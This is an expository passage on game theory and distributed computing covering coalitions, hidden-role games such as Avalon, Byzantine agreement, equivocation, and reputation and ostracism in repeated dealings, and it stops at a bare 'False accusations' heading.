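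For larger groups, the test works upwards from the smallest:

1. A single player's deviation counts if that player gains.
2. A pair's deviation counts if both gain and neither would then do better by breaking it alone.
3. A deviation by three players counts if all gain and no single member or pair among them has a further deviation that counts, and so on for larger groups.

One can picture the players discussing their strategies in a room and then leaving one at a time. Players who have left cannot change their strategies, but those still in the room can, alone or together. The test therefore accounts for betrayal among the plotters but not for a counteroffer from a player they left out.

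### Dividing 300 by majority vote

Counteroffers matter a lot when any two of three players can decide the outcome. Suppose the players have 300 to divide. They can talk in private before each writes down a division. If two of them write the same one, it takes effect. Otherwise, nobody gets anything.

| Private deal | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 agree to split the money | 150 | 150 | 0 |
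| 3 offers 2 a better deal | 0 | 170 | 130 |
| 1 offers 3 a better deal | 150 | 0 | 150 |

Player 2 betrays player 1 for an extra 20 and ends up with nothing. The last deal is also unstable, since player 2 can now offer either of the others more than 150. Every possible division has this problem, because someone must have a positive share, and the other two can always take it and split it between themselves. There is therefore no strong Nash equilibrium.

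There is no coalition-proof equilibrium either. The deal between players 2 and 3 gives them 170 and 130 respectively. If player 1 still writes down the equal split with player 2, player 2 would get only 150 by returning to that split, and player 3 would get nothing by breaking the deal. Neither gains by betraying the other, so the deal counts as a valid deviation from the equal split. But it is safe only because the test holds player 1's strategy fixed, and it may fail if player 1 can send player 3 one more message.

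With private channels, player 2 can respond to offers from players 1 and 3 by making both the same promise, then choose between them when it writes down a division. Public bargaining would prevent this, although the players could still outbid each other forever.

### Secret negotiations in the classroom

*Strategic Voting and Coalitions* (Stodder, 2005) describes a classroom game with the same three-way instability. The students form three blocs on a company's board, which must rank three goals: honesty, profit and government contracts. Only the top two goals will be achieved. The blocs first vote on which goal goes straight to the final, and the other two then compete for the remaining place.

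The Left prefers contracts, then honesty, then profit. The Centre prefers profit, then contracts, then honesty. The Right prefers honesty, then profit, then contracts. If every bloc votes for the goal it prefers, the goal that went straight to the final always wins. Each bloc therefore wants its favourite to go straight to the final, but it needs another bloc's vote to put it there and has to offer something in return. The blocs negotiate in secret, two at a time. Each pair meets twice, so a bloc can go back to one partner and describe, truthfully or not, what the other has offered.

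Suppose the Right helps the Centre send profit straight to the final. In return, the Centre promises to vote for honesty over contracts in the next round. The Right also promises to vote for profit over honesty in the final. Each bloc has promised to vote against its own interest. In Stodder's scoring, a bloc's favourite goal is worth 3, its second choice 2 and its least favourite 1. Each value is multiplied by 3 if the goal finishes first, by 2 if it finishes second and by 0 if it finishes last.

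| What the partners do | Final ranking | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their promises | profit, honesty, contracts | 7 | 11 | 12 |
| The Centre breaks its promise | profit, contracts, honesty | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| The Right breaks its promise | honesty, profit, contracts | 8 | 9 | 13 |

The Right gains only 1 by betraying the Centre at the end, but a purely self-interested bloc would still do it. The Centre would expect this and break its own promise first. Stodder shows that in every possible alliance, at least one partner can gain by betraying the other.

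In about a dozen informal classroom games, students formed alliances. They were more likely to attempt alliances in which either partner could betray the other than those in which only one could. For example, the Centre and the Right could reach the same ranking by sending honesty to the final, but then only the Right could break its word. Partners rarely kept their deals. Some did in a small class of executive MBA students, who met on Saturdays for two years and may have valued a good reputation.

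The compromise scores are close to the best ones, which probably made agreement easier. Stodder cites experimental evidence that large differences in rewards make such agreements harder. All the negotiations were secret, so the games don't show how public negotiation would have changed the results. Moellers and colleagues compared private and open chat in their supplier experiment, but the supplier was always part of the deal, whereas any bloc could be left out in Stodder's game.

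### When one of the deceivers tells the truth

Two players can deceive a third without both lying. Suppose player 3 can propose plan A or plan B and needs one other vote to pass it. If the proposal fails, nothing changes. Player 3 does not know the others' preferences and relies on what they announce.

| Player | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | no change | B |
| 2 | A | B | no change |
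| 3 | B | A | no change |

If everyone is honest, player 3 proposes B, and player 2 votes for it because player 2 prefers B to no change. But if player 2 claims to prefer no change to B, player 3 expects B to fail and proposes A instead. Everyone then votes for A, which is consistent with their announced preferences, so the vote does not reveal the lie.

Player 1 does best by telling the truth. If it claimed to like B, player 3 would propose B and count on player 1's vote. No lie by player 1 could bring about plan A while player 2 stayed honest, because player 2's vote is enough to pass B. More generally, whenever two players in a simple three-person voting game can deceive the third, one of them always does best by announcing its true preferences.

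If only player 1 knows everyone's preferences, it can use this knowledge only by telling player 2 in private that a lie would work. Player 3 could check everything player 1 said in public and find nothing false, although player 1 took part in the deception by keeping quiet about player 2's lie. Player 3 could test player 2's claim by proposing B anyway, but if the claim were true, player 3 would lose both plans.

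### When the players don't know who is on their side

In hidden-role games, such as *Mafia* and *The Resistance: Avalon*, players secretly belong to one of two teams, and only the minority knows who is on which team. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines an equilibrium for these games as the majority's best joint strategy against a minority that knows the strategy and responds as well as it can. The majority has to choose first because, if the minority did, all the majority players could identify themselves with a password that the minority had no way of knowing.

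Their main example extends the coin game to n players. One player, chosen at random, is the adversary, and only that player knows it. The majority wins only if all n players choose the same side. With three players, this is the earlier game with player 3's heads and tails swapped, except that neither partner knows who the other is.

| Players | Roles hidden, no talk or public talk only | Roles hidden, private talk | Roles known, secret coordination |
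|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 1/11 | 1/2 |
| n | 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ | 1/(n + 1) | 1/2 |

Public talk fails for the same reason as the overheard coin flip. The adversary pretends to belong to the majority, listens to everything, and chooses the side the others are less likely to choose. Private talk also fails with three players, because each partner is as likely to confide in the adversary as in the other partner, but it helps considerably in larger groups.

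With five players, the majority can use a trusted go-between that draws one of 12 sets of instructions at random. Two of the sets tell everyone to choose the same side. In the other ten, one player's instruction differs from everyone else's, which amounts to a guess that this player is the adversary and will disobey. Each player learns only their own instruction. An adversary who receives "heads" therefore faces six equally likely possibilities:

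- All the others also have heads, so the adversary must choose tails to stop them winning.
- All the others have tails, so the adversary must choose heads.
- One of the four others has a different instruction from the rest, so the majority has already failed. There are four such cases.

The adversary cannot guard against both cases in which the other players agree, so the majority wins one time in six. An adversary who disobeys five times out of six prevents the majority from winning more often than that, whatever the instructions are.

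The players can replace the go-between, who might be as untrustworthy as the auctioneer, with secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique that lets a group calculate a result without anyone seeing the others' inputs. This works if more than half of the players are honest and each pair has a private channel. Private channels also make the majority's best strategy easier to compute. Carminati and colleagues give an efficient method for a fixed number of players, provided the minority acts as a single player. With public talk alone, the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient general method probably does not exist.

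Even when players can talk privately, hiding the roles can greatly reduce the majority's chance of winning. Suppose a game has five players, two of them adversaries, and the majority would be certain to win if the roles were public. In the worst case, hiding the roles lowers the majority's chance to one in ten, which is the chance of guessing at the start which two players are the adversaries.

A small shared secret can let two players beat a third every time, even without private talk. Suppose two of three players hold identical cards marked "good" and the third holds a "bad" card. All three vote for a player, and that player's team wins. The bad player can claim to be good, so the good players win at most two thirds of the time. Now suppose that one good card is red and the other blue. All three players publicly announce their colour and elect someone whose colour nobody else has claimed.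 If the bad player claims red or blue, the only player to claim the other colour must be good. If the bad player claims neither, the good players elect one of the two players who claimed red or blue. The good team now always wins because each good player can tell from their own card which card the other holds.

### Computed results for Avalon

In *Avalon*, players propose and vote on teams for a series of missions. The majority needs three successful missions, but a minority player on a mission can make it fail. Some versions include Merlin, a majority player who knows who all the minority players are, except for Mordred if that role is in play. The minority also wins if it identifies Merlin at the end, so Merlin has to guide the others without being too obvious.

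A five-player game has about 10⁵⁶ possible situations, but Carminati and colleagues found simplifications that let them solve it exactly for players with private channels. The table shows how often the majority wins if both sides play optimally. Every version has two minority players.

| Special roles | Five players | Six players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| Merlin | 66.7% | 75.0% |
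| Merlin and one Mordred | 41.0% | 52.5% |
| Merlin and two Mordreds | 27.8% | 29.1% |

The figures for the two simplest versions match those Paul Christiano worked out by hand in 2018 for players who can whisper to each other.

With two Mordreds, Merlin knows nothing useful and can still lose the game for the majority if the minority guesses who Merlin is. Yet the majority's chance of winning the five-player game falls only from 30% to 27.8%, rather than to the 20% that a one-in-three random guess would suggest. The drop is small because the Merlin card, like the coloured cards, makes one majority player different from the others, and the majority can use this to coordinate.

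These percentages are a poor guide to how well people would do. Carminati and colleagues suspect that humans could not understand most of the optimal strategies. People also cannot run cryptographic protocols at a table, and they often have to talk in public. Language models that play such games also converse in ordinary language. Nobody yet knows how to compute the corresponding results for public talk, or even whether a finite calculation could always produce them.

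## Comparing messages to expose contradictions

A player who tells B one thing and C another relies on B and C not comparing what they heard. In the ticket example, A's scheme would fail if the two buyers showed each other the promises A had made them before paying. But B can learn what A told C only from C, and either of them could lie when comparing messages.

### Three generals and one traitor

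Computer engineers face this problem when a faulty component sends conflicting information to different parts of a system. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, present it as a story about generals who surround a city and communicate only by messenger. A commander, A, orders two lieutenants, B and C, to attack or retreat. One of the three may be a traitor, who can send any message to anyone, and the loyal generals don't know who it is. They want a procedure that always meets two conditions:

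1. All loyal lieutenants carry out the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, they carry out the order the commander gave.

The lieutenants therefore tell each other what A ordered. Suppose A tells C to attack, but B reports that A said to retreat. There are two possible explanations:

- A is loyal and ordered both lieutenants to attack, and B is lying about A.
- A is a traitor who told B to retreat, and B is telling the truth.

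C hears the same messages whether A is loyal or the traitor. If A is loyal, the second condition requires C to attack. Since C cannot tell the two cases apart, C has to attack even when A is the traitor.

Now suppose A is the traitor. A has told B to retreat, but C reports that A said to attack. For all B knows, A is loyal and C is lying, so B has to retreat. C attacks, so the two loyal lieutenants act differently, which violates the first condition. Asking more questions does not help if the traitor lies consistently.

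Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this one are often misleading in this field, and refer readers to a rigorous proof published in 1980. They also show that a looser requirement, that loyal lieutenants attack within ten minutes of each other, is just as hard to meet. Graham (1989) asked in *On the Improbability of Reaching Byzantine Agreements* how often generals can agree when success is not guaranteed. With three generals and one traitor, the best achievable probability of agreement is about 0.62 in one of the two models he considered.

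Outside such worst cases, C may be able to make a good guess about who is lying. Suppose A gives contradictory orders on 20 of 100 occasions, and B always reports them accurately. On the other 80, B falsely reports a contradiction one time in twenty, or 4 times. Then 20 of the 24 contradictions C hears about are real, and C should suspect A. If B had a grudge against A and made up a contradiction on half of the 80 occasions, only 20 of the 60 reported contradictions would be real, and C should suspect B.

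Such estimates require C to know something about B's motives. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, explains that computer scientists have usually avoided assumptions about motives because a malicious participant's goals are hard to specify. In *Byzantine Agreement with a Rational Adversary*, Groce, Katz and colleagues found that many classical impossibility results no longer hold when the deceiver is known to pursue certain kinds of goals.

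### Why more than two thirds must be loyal

A fourth general, D, makes it possible to outvote a single traitor. A sends an order to B, C and D. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order they received, then follows the majority of the three versions.

If A is loyal and D is the traitor, B hears "attack" from both A and C, and C hears it from both A and B, so D's reports make no difference. If A is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and report accurately, so they all see the same three orders and reach the same decision. For example, if A tells B and C to attack and D to retreat, all three attack.

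In general, coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals, so more than two thirds must be loyal. Six generals, for example, cannot cope with two traitors. If they had a method that worked, three generals could use it by each playing the parts of two of the six. A single traitor among the three would control only two parts, which the method could handle. Three generals could therefore cope with one traitor, which the earlier argument shows is impossible.

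The number of messages required grows quickly. Four generals need 9 messages to deal with one traitor. Seven generals facing two traitors need 156 with the same method, because they must also report what others told them about the order.

These results apply to what Lamport and colleagues call oral messages, whose contents the sender fully controls. B can therefore attribute anything to A. The results also assume that messages arrive intact, that recipients know who sent them, and that everyone can tell when an expected message is missing.

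### What signatures change

Suppose A has to sign every order, nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, and everyone can check signatures. B can no longer invent an order from a loyal A, because C will ask to see the signed copy. If A signs "attack" for C and "retreat" for B, the lieutenants can exchange copies. Each then holds two contradictory orders from A and knows A is a traitor. They can follow a rule agreed in advance, such as retreating whenever the orders conflict.

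Signatures work because they are transferable evidence, which a recipient can show to others as proof of who said what. With signatures, three generals can cope with one traitor. Lamport and colleagues give a procedure that works for any number of traitors, although withstanding more traitors takes more rounds.

The loyal generals must still be able to reach one another without relying on traitors to pass on their messages. If an auctioneer is the only link between two bidders, signatures stop her from altering their messages but not from withholding them. Traitors may also share their signing keys, so a contradictory message signed with A's key might come from an accomplice rather than from A.

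### Making contradictions impossible

Another approach is to prevent A from sending B and C different messages. Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen (2012), in *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement*, describe equivocation as an act involving a liar and two honest recipients. If A can address B and C only through a channel that delivers the same message to both, C no longer needs B to report what A said.

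A group that may contain f liars needs more than 3f members to reach agreement if they communicate only through private messages. More than 2f members are enough if everyone receives the same version of every message. For ten liars, this lowers the minimum from 31 members to 21. Jaffe and colleagues call this difference the "price of equivocation".

Broadcasts within groups of three can be enough for the sizes in between. If there are n = 2f + h members, where h is between 1 and f, the smallest number of these trios that is enough is proportional to n³/h² when n is large. With a bare honest majority (h = 1), the number needed grows as fast as the number of possible trios. If h is a fixed share of n, it grows only as fast as n. But the trios must be chosen carefully, and there is probably no efficient general way to check whether a given set is sufficient.

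A shared channel does not guarantee that everyone receives the same message. Lamport and colleagues point out that if a faulty device puts a borderline signal on a wire, some computers may read it as 0 and others as 1.

### When messages can arrive late

A broadcast delivers the same message to both listeners. A weaker safeguard prevents A from sending conflicting messages but does not ensure that its messages arrive together. *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, 2012) studies this safeguard in asynchronous networks, where messages eventually arrive but can take any amount of time. Earlier researchers had proposed using trusted hardware to prevent equivocation and claimed that this reduced the number of participants required from 3f + 1 to 2f + 1. Clement and colleagues proved that the reduction requires both non-equivocation and transferable evidence.

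The blog Decentralized Thoughts explains the proof with three participants, which can be retold with the generals' orders.

Suppose first that the generals sign their messages but A can still equivocate. A sends "attack" to C and "retreat" to B, and the network delays all messages between the lieutenants. C cannot wait for B indefinitely, because B might have broken down. C therefore attacks, and B retreats for the same reason. The signed orders will eventually prove that A lied, but only after the lieutenants have acted on them.

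Now suppose that nobody can equivocate, but messages are unsigned. A is honest and sends "attack" to both lieutenants, but C's copy is late. B, who is dishonest, tells C that the order was to retreat. C cannot distinguish this from a case in which A ordered a retreat and B is an honest lieutenant who is already carrying it out. C would have to retreat in that case, so C must also retreat here, contrary to A's order. The hardware does not prevent this, because B has given only one version of the order.

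Decentralized Thoughts notes a gap in this argument, which is that A could wait to act until it hears which order C accepted. A weaker form of agreement might therefore be possible without transferable evidence. With both safeguards, 2f + 1 participants are enough. Clement and colleagues showed how to convert any procedure that works when f participants break down into one that works when f participants lie, without adding participants.

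Authentication is not necessarily transferable. B may recognise A's voice on the telephone and be certain who is speaking, but cannot pass that certainty on to C. Some computer methods for authenticating messages have the same limitation.

### Replacing a mediator with talk

Players who can check one another's messages may not need a mediator. In an auction, for example, a trusted mediator could collect the bids privately and announce only the winner and the price. In 2006, Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern worked out how many players are needed to achieve the same results by talking among themselves. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2018) showed that smaller groups cannot do so in general, although they may in particular games.

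These results allow for up to k players who collude when it benefits them and up to t others who may do anything because their goals are unknown. Talk can replace the mediator whenever there are more than 3k + 3t players, which means that colluders and arbitrary deviators together make up less than a third of the group. The same limit applies to traitors among the generals. The colluders then cannot gain by departing from the procedure, and the arbitrary deviators cannot make the others worse off.

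With additional safeguards, smaller groups are sufficient. The last column shows the smallest group that can cope with one player of each kind.

| What the players have besides private channels | Number of players needed | Minimum for k = 1, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | more than 3k + 3t | 7 |
| Known preferences and a punishment | more than 2k + 3t | 6 |
| Public messages | more than 2k + 2t | 5 |
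| Cryptography | more than k + 3t | 5 |
| Cryptography and a trusted directory of signing keys | more than k + t | 3 |

In the last three rows, the result is approximate, and a player may still gain a small amount by deviating. When k is 0, the condition for public messages is an honest majority.

A punishment is an action that leaves every player worse off than the original plan, such as refusing to trade at all. It matters most in small groups. If one player may deviate for profit and nobody is malicious, four players can replace a mediator without a punishment, but three players generally need a punishment to do so. In some three-player games, the players also cannot set a maximum number of rounds of talk in advance, because the threat of punishment would stop working before the talk ended.

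Asynchronous talk requires larger groups. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) gives a method that uses only private channels and works for more than 4k + 4t players, or more than 3k + 3t if the players accept a small error.

Private channels help the honest players here, as they do in the hidden-role games. But Abraham, Dolev and Halpern acknowledge that their methods replace trust in the mediator with trust in channels that nobody can intercept and, for the smallest groups, in the directory of keys.

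### Tolerating a deceiver without identifying one

A group can protect itself against a liar without knowing who it is. Suppose again that A tells B and C to attack and D to retreat. The three lieutenants tell each other their orders, follow the majority and attack. B has heard "attack" from A and C, but D has reported an order to retreat. B cannot tell whether A gave D a different order or D is lying, and neither can C.

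D, however, can work out who the traitor is. B and C both report "attack", and they cannot both be lying if there is only one traitor, so A must have given contradictory orders. But D cannot prove this to B and C, because a lying D would say the same thing. D could prove it by showing them an order to retreat signed by A.

Knowing that a procedure has failed can also be useful, even if nobody knows who caused the failure. *Unconditional Byzantine Agreement and Multi-Party Computation Secure Against Dishonest Minorities from Scratch*, by Fitzi, Gisin and colleagues, shows that a group can cope even if more than a third of its members cheat, provided it accepts that the cheaters may prevent the procedure from finishing. If they do, all the players agree that it has failed and can refuse to act on the result, although they may not know whom to exclude next time.

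### What comparison cannot catch

Comparing messages cannot expose a lie that A tells everyone. If A tells both B and C that its ticket is for the front row when it is for the back, the messages they receive match. Lamport and colleagues note that their procedures only ensure that all the working computers use the same input, which may still be meaningless. They recommend several radars for a missile defence system so that its computers do not depend on a single source. B and C would likewise have to check the seating plan or ask someone who has seen the ticket.

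Players cannot compare messages if one of them was never sent. If A tells B about a cancelled show and says nothing to C, C has no message to show B. A missing message is suspicious only if C knows that A should have sent one and by when. Suppose A has to send a message by noon, delivery takes at most ten minutes, and the players' clocks differ by at most two minutes. If nothing has arrived by 12:12, C can conclude that A did not send it. Most conversations have no such deadline, and A may have no duty to speak. In the coin game, the partners could beat player 3 without telling it anything.

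A can also mislead people by telling each of them only part of the truth. Suppose A tells B that the show has good reviews and tells C that the seat has a good view, but tells neither that the lead singer has cancelled. Both statements are true, so B and C find no contradiction when they compare them. Comparing messages reveals an omission only if A told someone the missing fact.

Comparing messages also cannot reveal that A will break a promise later. Suppose A promises the ticket only to B and then sells it at the door to D, who offers more. If B and C compared messages before the sale, they would find only one promise. A contradicts it later through its conduct, not in another message. If the promise was signed, B can at least prove afterwards that A broke it.

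Finally, comparison can fail if it leaves someone out, which is how some of the auctioneer's safe deviations survive a conversation between two bidders.

### Why recipients may not share their messages

An accomplice has a reason to keep quiet. The retailer with the secret supply contract, for example, would lose its advantage by showing the contract to its rival.

Victims may also prefer silence. Suppose B and C have each paid A for the same ticket, which is worth 3, and A will not give refunds. B then discovers that A made C the same promise. If B tells C and A still picks one of them at random, B gets 1.5 on average. B could instead offer to say nothing in return for the ticket. If A agrees, B gets the full 3 but has joined in deceiving C. Victims may also stay silent because they expect to deal with A again or are reluctant to admit that they were fooled.

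Players who share messages they have received can also reveal things about themselves. In Stodder's classroom game, a bloc that showed one partner its correspondence with another might have exposed its own double-dealing. A bidder might reveal how much a licence is worth to it. Refusing to share is therefore weak evidence of guilt.

Players who are willing to compare messages may still worry about showing theirs first. If B goes first, C can invent a message that matches or contradicts B's. Signatures prevent C from inventing messages, and sealed commitments, like those in cryptographic auctions, can make both players choose what to show before either sees the other's messages. But C could still choose which genuine messages to commit.

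When evidence is transferable, only one of two recipients has to share it to expose a contradiction. If B gives C a signed promise that contradicts the one C received, C can prove the contradiction to anyone. If both refuse to share, each has only a promise that looks innocent on its own. A monitor that could read both channels would not need their cooperation, but it would still have to decide whether the messages contradicted each other.

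### Honest statements that look contradictory

Clement and colleagues define equivocation narrowly, as sending different messages to different recipients in the same round when the rules require the same one. Computer protocols specify which messages have to match, but ordinary conversation rarely does.

Many differences between messages are harmless because the speaker has adapted each message to its recipient. An organiser may ask B to arrive at six and C at eight because B is setting up the chairs. A seller may quote two customers different prices without promising them the same terms. These messages become evidence of deception only if the organiser told both B and C that everyone would arrive together, or if the seller promised equal prices.

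Messages can also differ because the facts have changed. If A tells B at noon that the ticket is available and tells C at one o'clock that it is sold, both statements may be true. Lamport and colleagues describe the same problem with two computers that read a working clock just as it advances, so one may get the old time and the other the new one.

A dishonest recipient can exploit an honest speaker's change of plan to frame them. Suppose that on Monday A signs an order to attack, and on Tuesday A signs an order to retreat. If the orders are undated, B could present Monday's order as current and accuse A of issuing contradictory instructions. Lamport and colleagues recommend adding sequence numbers to signed messages so that recipients can tell one decision from the next.

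Identical messages can produce conflicting beliefs. If A tells both buyers "I'll see you right", each may expect the ticket. If the buyers compare messages, they learn only that A used the same words with both, and A can later claim it never promised the ticket to either.

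## Repeated dealings and the spread of news about betrayal

Players who compare messages can expose a double-dealer before anyone acts on the false promises. If the deception is discovered only afterwards, those who learn of it can still refuse to deal with that player again. A player who expects this may keep promises to protect future gains. Private channels weaken this incentive because they limit how many partners find out about a betrayal.

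### What a betrayal costs later

Suppose A meets one of four partners, chosen at random, in each period. A earns 1 from a meeting if it keeps its word and 2 if it cheats. A partner who knows that A has cheated refuses to deal with it again, so A earns nothing from later meetings with that partner. Some programs that play the board game *Diplomacy* similarly turn against players who break agreements.

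The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much A values a payoff one period from now compared with the same payoff today. It can also stand for the probability that there will be another period. A payoff of 1 in every later period is worth

δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ)

today. Cheating earns A an extra 1 now. If only the victim finds out, A loses 1 in the quarter of later periods in which it would have met that partner. Honesty therefore pays if

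1 ≤ ¼ × δ/(1 − δ), which gives δ ≥ 0.8.

If all four partners find out at once, A loses 1 in every later period, and honesty pays if

1 ≤ δ/(1 − δ), which gives δ ≥ 0.5.

A player with a discount factor of 0.7 would therefore cheat partners who keep their dealings to themselves, but not partners who warn each other immediately.

Even a short delay in the news makes cheating more profitable. If the other three partners hear one period late, A has a three-quarters chance of meeting one of them in the meantime and will cheat that one too, so cheating is worth 2 + ¾ × 2δ in total. Permanent honesty is worth 1/(1 − δ), which matches or exceeds the value of cheating only if δ is 2/3 or more.

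| Who learns that A cheated | Lowest discount factor at which A stays honest |
|---|---|
| Only the victim | 0.80 |
| The victim at once, the other three one period later | 0.67 |
| All four at once | 0.50 |

Pooled punishment has this advantage because A can cheat only one partner before the rest react. Suppose instead that A meets all four in every period. If only victims react, cheating one partner gains A 1 now and loses 1 in every later period, so honesty requires a discount factor of at least 0.5. If all four react to any betrayal, a discount factor of 0.2 is enough to stop A from cheating just one of them. But A would then do better to cheat all four at once, which gains 4 now and loses 4 in every later period, so honesty still requires at least 0.5. The ticket seller was in this position because it collected from both buyers before either knew about the other.

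### Why a victim may keep quiet

The lower thresholds depend on victims warning the others. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, ask whether a victim would want to. In their example, Ann, Bob and Carol meet in pairs at random times, and the third person sees neither when a pair meets nor what happens. At each meeting, each partner chooses an effort a, which lowers their own payoff by a² and raises the other's by a + a². If both choose the same effort, each gains a. If one shirks while the other works, the shirker gains a + a². Higher effort is better for both, but it also makes shirking more tempting.

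If each pair meets at rate λ and players discount the future at rate r, continued cooperation with one partner is worth λa/r, which equals a when λ = r.

If each pair relies on its own punishments, a player who shirks when the agreed effort is a gains a² today but loses future cooperation worth a, so the pair can sustain an effort of at most 1. If everyone automatically learned of any betrayal, the cheat would lose future cooperation with both partners, worth 2a, and effort could reach 2. If news travels only when people meet, Ann might cheat Bob, then meet Carol before Bob does and cheat her too. Effort could then be at most 1.25, even if Bob always told the truth.

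But Bob does better by hiding what Ann did. Suppose Ann has cheated him and he now meets Carol, who has heard nothing. If he tells her, both of them shun Ann for good. Bob and Carol then have only each other to lose, so they can sustain an effort of only 1. Bob gets 1 today and a future worth 1, or 2 in total. If he says nothing, Carol doesn't know that Ann's betrayal has left him with less reason to behave well, so she works at the usual 1.25. By shirking, Bob then gets 1.25 + 1.25², or about 2.81.

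Bob would report Ann only if the usual effort were no more than 1, a level that pairs can sustain without any reports. Ali and Miller prove more generally that permanent ostracism, in which innocent players share all they know and shun offenders forever, never gives anyone a higher expected payoff than two-party punishment. Players in the model can hide past meetings but cannot invent or alter them, so the problem is that they may withhold evidence they have. A signed message from Ann would not help Carol if Bob chose to withhold it.

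Forgiveness gives Bob a reason to speak. If Ann will eventually return to the group, Bob wants to be in good standing when she does. In Ali and Miller's construction, each offender has a separate clock that rings at a random time, and the others then resume cooperation with that offender. If Bob cheated Carol, he might still be an outcast when Ann came back. The clocks have to be separate, because the same construction does no better than two-party punishment if everyone returns at once. With n players, forgiveness improves on permanent ostracism if

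r < 2λ(n − 3).

When λ and r are equal, this holds for any group of four or more. Ali and Miller also found an arrangement for three players, in which an offender earns forgiveness by working while an innocent partner shirks. They suggest that these incentives help explain why field studies of traders and rural communities so often find forgiveness, although earlier theory favoured the harshest punishments.

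Bob's silence works because Carol does not know that he has met Ann. If all meeting times were public, Carol could ask for evidence of what happened and treat a refusal as an admission. Permanent ostracism would then be effective. But if the players could prove only that they had met, Ann and Bob would both claim that the meeting had gone well.

Bob gains by hiding a betrayal only if he can also cheat Carol. Ali and Miller (2020), in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, find that the need for truthful reports keeps the volume of trade low when both sides can gain by cheating, but not when only one side can. For instance, a buyer who always pays in advance cannot cheat the next seller, so he gains nothing by hiding what the last seller did.

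### Punishment without reports

A group can also punish a cheat without anyone reporting the betrayal. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community whose members keep changing partners can sustain cooperation even if they know only their own experience. Anyone who meets a cheat stops cooperating with everybody, and their later partners do the same. This process, which economists call contagion, gradually destroys cooperation and eventually hurts the original cheat too.

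Contagion can be slow. If 16 people pair up at random in each round, the number who have stopped cooperating can at most double each time, so contagion takes at least four rounds to spread from one person to everyone. It also harms innocent people, and Ali and Miller point out that a victim may be tempted to keep cooperating to delay the collapse. Acemoglu and Wolitzky write in *Sustaining Cooperation* that exclusion supports cooperation in small groups whose members can observe one another accurately, while contagion can support it in large groups with less information.

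Kandori's other solution gives each player a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, which changes systematically with the player's conduct. A community can then achieve any mutually beneficial outcome. With labels, nobody needs to ask victims what happened, but the solution assumes that somebody updates the labels correctly. If the updates depend on victims' reports, Bob has the same reason as before to stay silent.

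Wolitzky (2012), in *Cooperation with Network Monitoring*, measures how much the speed of the news matters. In this model, each player sees some of the others' actions perfectly and none of the rest. When everyone is equally well observed, the highest level of cooperation that the group can reliably sustain depends on a single figure, the "effective contagiousness" of the network. This is the sum, over all periods t, of δᵗ times the expected number of players who have learned of a betrayal by period t, where δ is the discount factor. For the four partners in the first example and a δ of 0.8, the sum is 5 if only the victim ever knows, 17 if the rest hear one period later and 20 if all learn at once. The partners thus lose much less from a one-period delay than from complete secrecy. In a fixed network, letting more players observe one another raises the level of cooperation for all of them.

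### When players talk only to their neighbours

A double-dealer may be the only link between its partners. *Communication with tokens in repeated games on networks* (Wolitzky, 2015) describes three players in a line, where player 2 deals with players 1 and 3, who have no contact with each other. If player 2 cheats player 1, player 3 can hear about it only from player 2, who has an incentive to hide it.

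Talk can fully replace public information only if the network is 2-connected, meaning that the remaining players can still reach one another after any one player is removed. A ring of four players is 2-connected, but a line of three is not, because removing the middle player cuts the other two off from each other.

Physical tokens can solve the problem when the players are arranged in a line. Only the players at the ends start with tokens. Player 1 gives player 2 tokens for good behaviour, and player 2 must show them to player 3. Player 2 can claim anything in words but cannot produce tokens it does not have. The tokens need no markings or signatures, but they must be divisible, and everyone must know how many each player started with.

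A related result concerns patient players. Folk theorems state that players who care enough about the future can sustain any feasible payoffs, as long as each player gets more than the least that the others could force on it. Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, proves such a theorem for players who observe and talk only to their neighbours. It holds for every game that meets the assumptions if and only if the network is 2-connected. Laclau, in *Local Communication in Repeated Games with Local Monitoring*, had obtained a similar result for four players. Benso's proof relies on these assumptions:

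- Players are very patient and know the whole network.
- Messages cost nothing, and players can send them in every period.
- A player can address any group of neighbours, but everyone in that group receives the same message.
- At most one player breaks the rules in any period, whether by cheating or by lying.
- The possible payoffs vary enough for the group to reward those who carry out a punishment.

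Suppose four players sit in a ring in the order A, B, C, D. If A cheats, B and D both see it and tell C. If B instead accuses A falsely, C has to detect the lie. Benso's rules require B to send each report to both its neighbours, A and C, with a new random number attached. A recognises the lie and sends B's number to C through D as a warning. Only B's neighbours could know that number, so C can tell that the warning is genuine. C believes an accusation only after hearing it repeatedly without receiving such a warning.

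As a result, no player ever accepts a false accusation, and everyone eventually hears about a real betrayal. If the longest ring in the network has m players, the news may take up to 1 + (m − 3)(2m − 3) periods to reach everyone, which is 6 periods for a ring of four and 120 for a ring of ten. A player with a discount factor of 0.99 gives a loss 120 periods away only about 30% of the weight of a loss today.

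Benso's players also have more witnesses than Ann, Bob and Carol do. When Ann cheats Bob, only Bob sees it. In Benso's model, each player takes one action per period, and all of its neighbours observe it. Everyone in a 2-connected network of three or more players has at least two neighbours, so no single witness can suppress the news. The theorem also assumes unlimited patience. If Ali and Miller's pairs were that patient, they could sustain any level of effort without help from third parties.

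The assumption of one rule-breaker at a time fails when a rule-breaker has accomplices. In the ring of four, if B and D both help A, C hears nothing from either direction. Benso conjectures that protection against k simultaneous rule-breakers requires every two players to be on k separate rings. How to deal with coalitions of rule-breakers remains an open problem.

### False accusations

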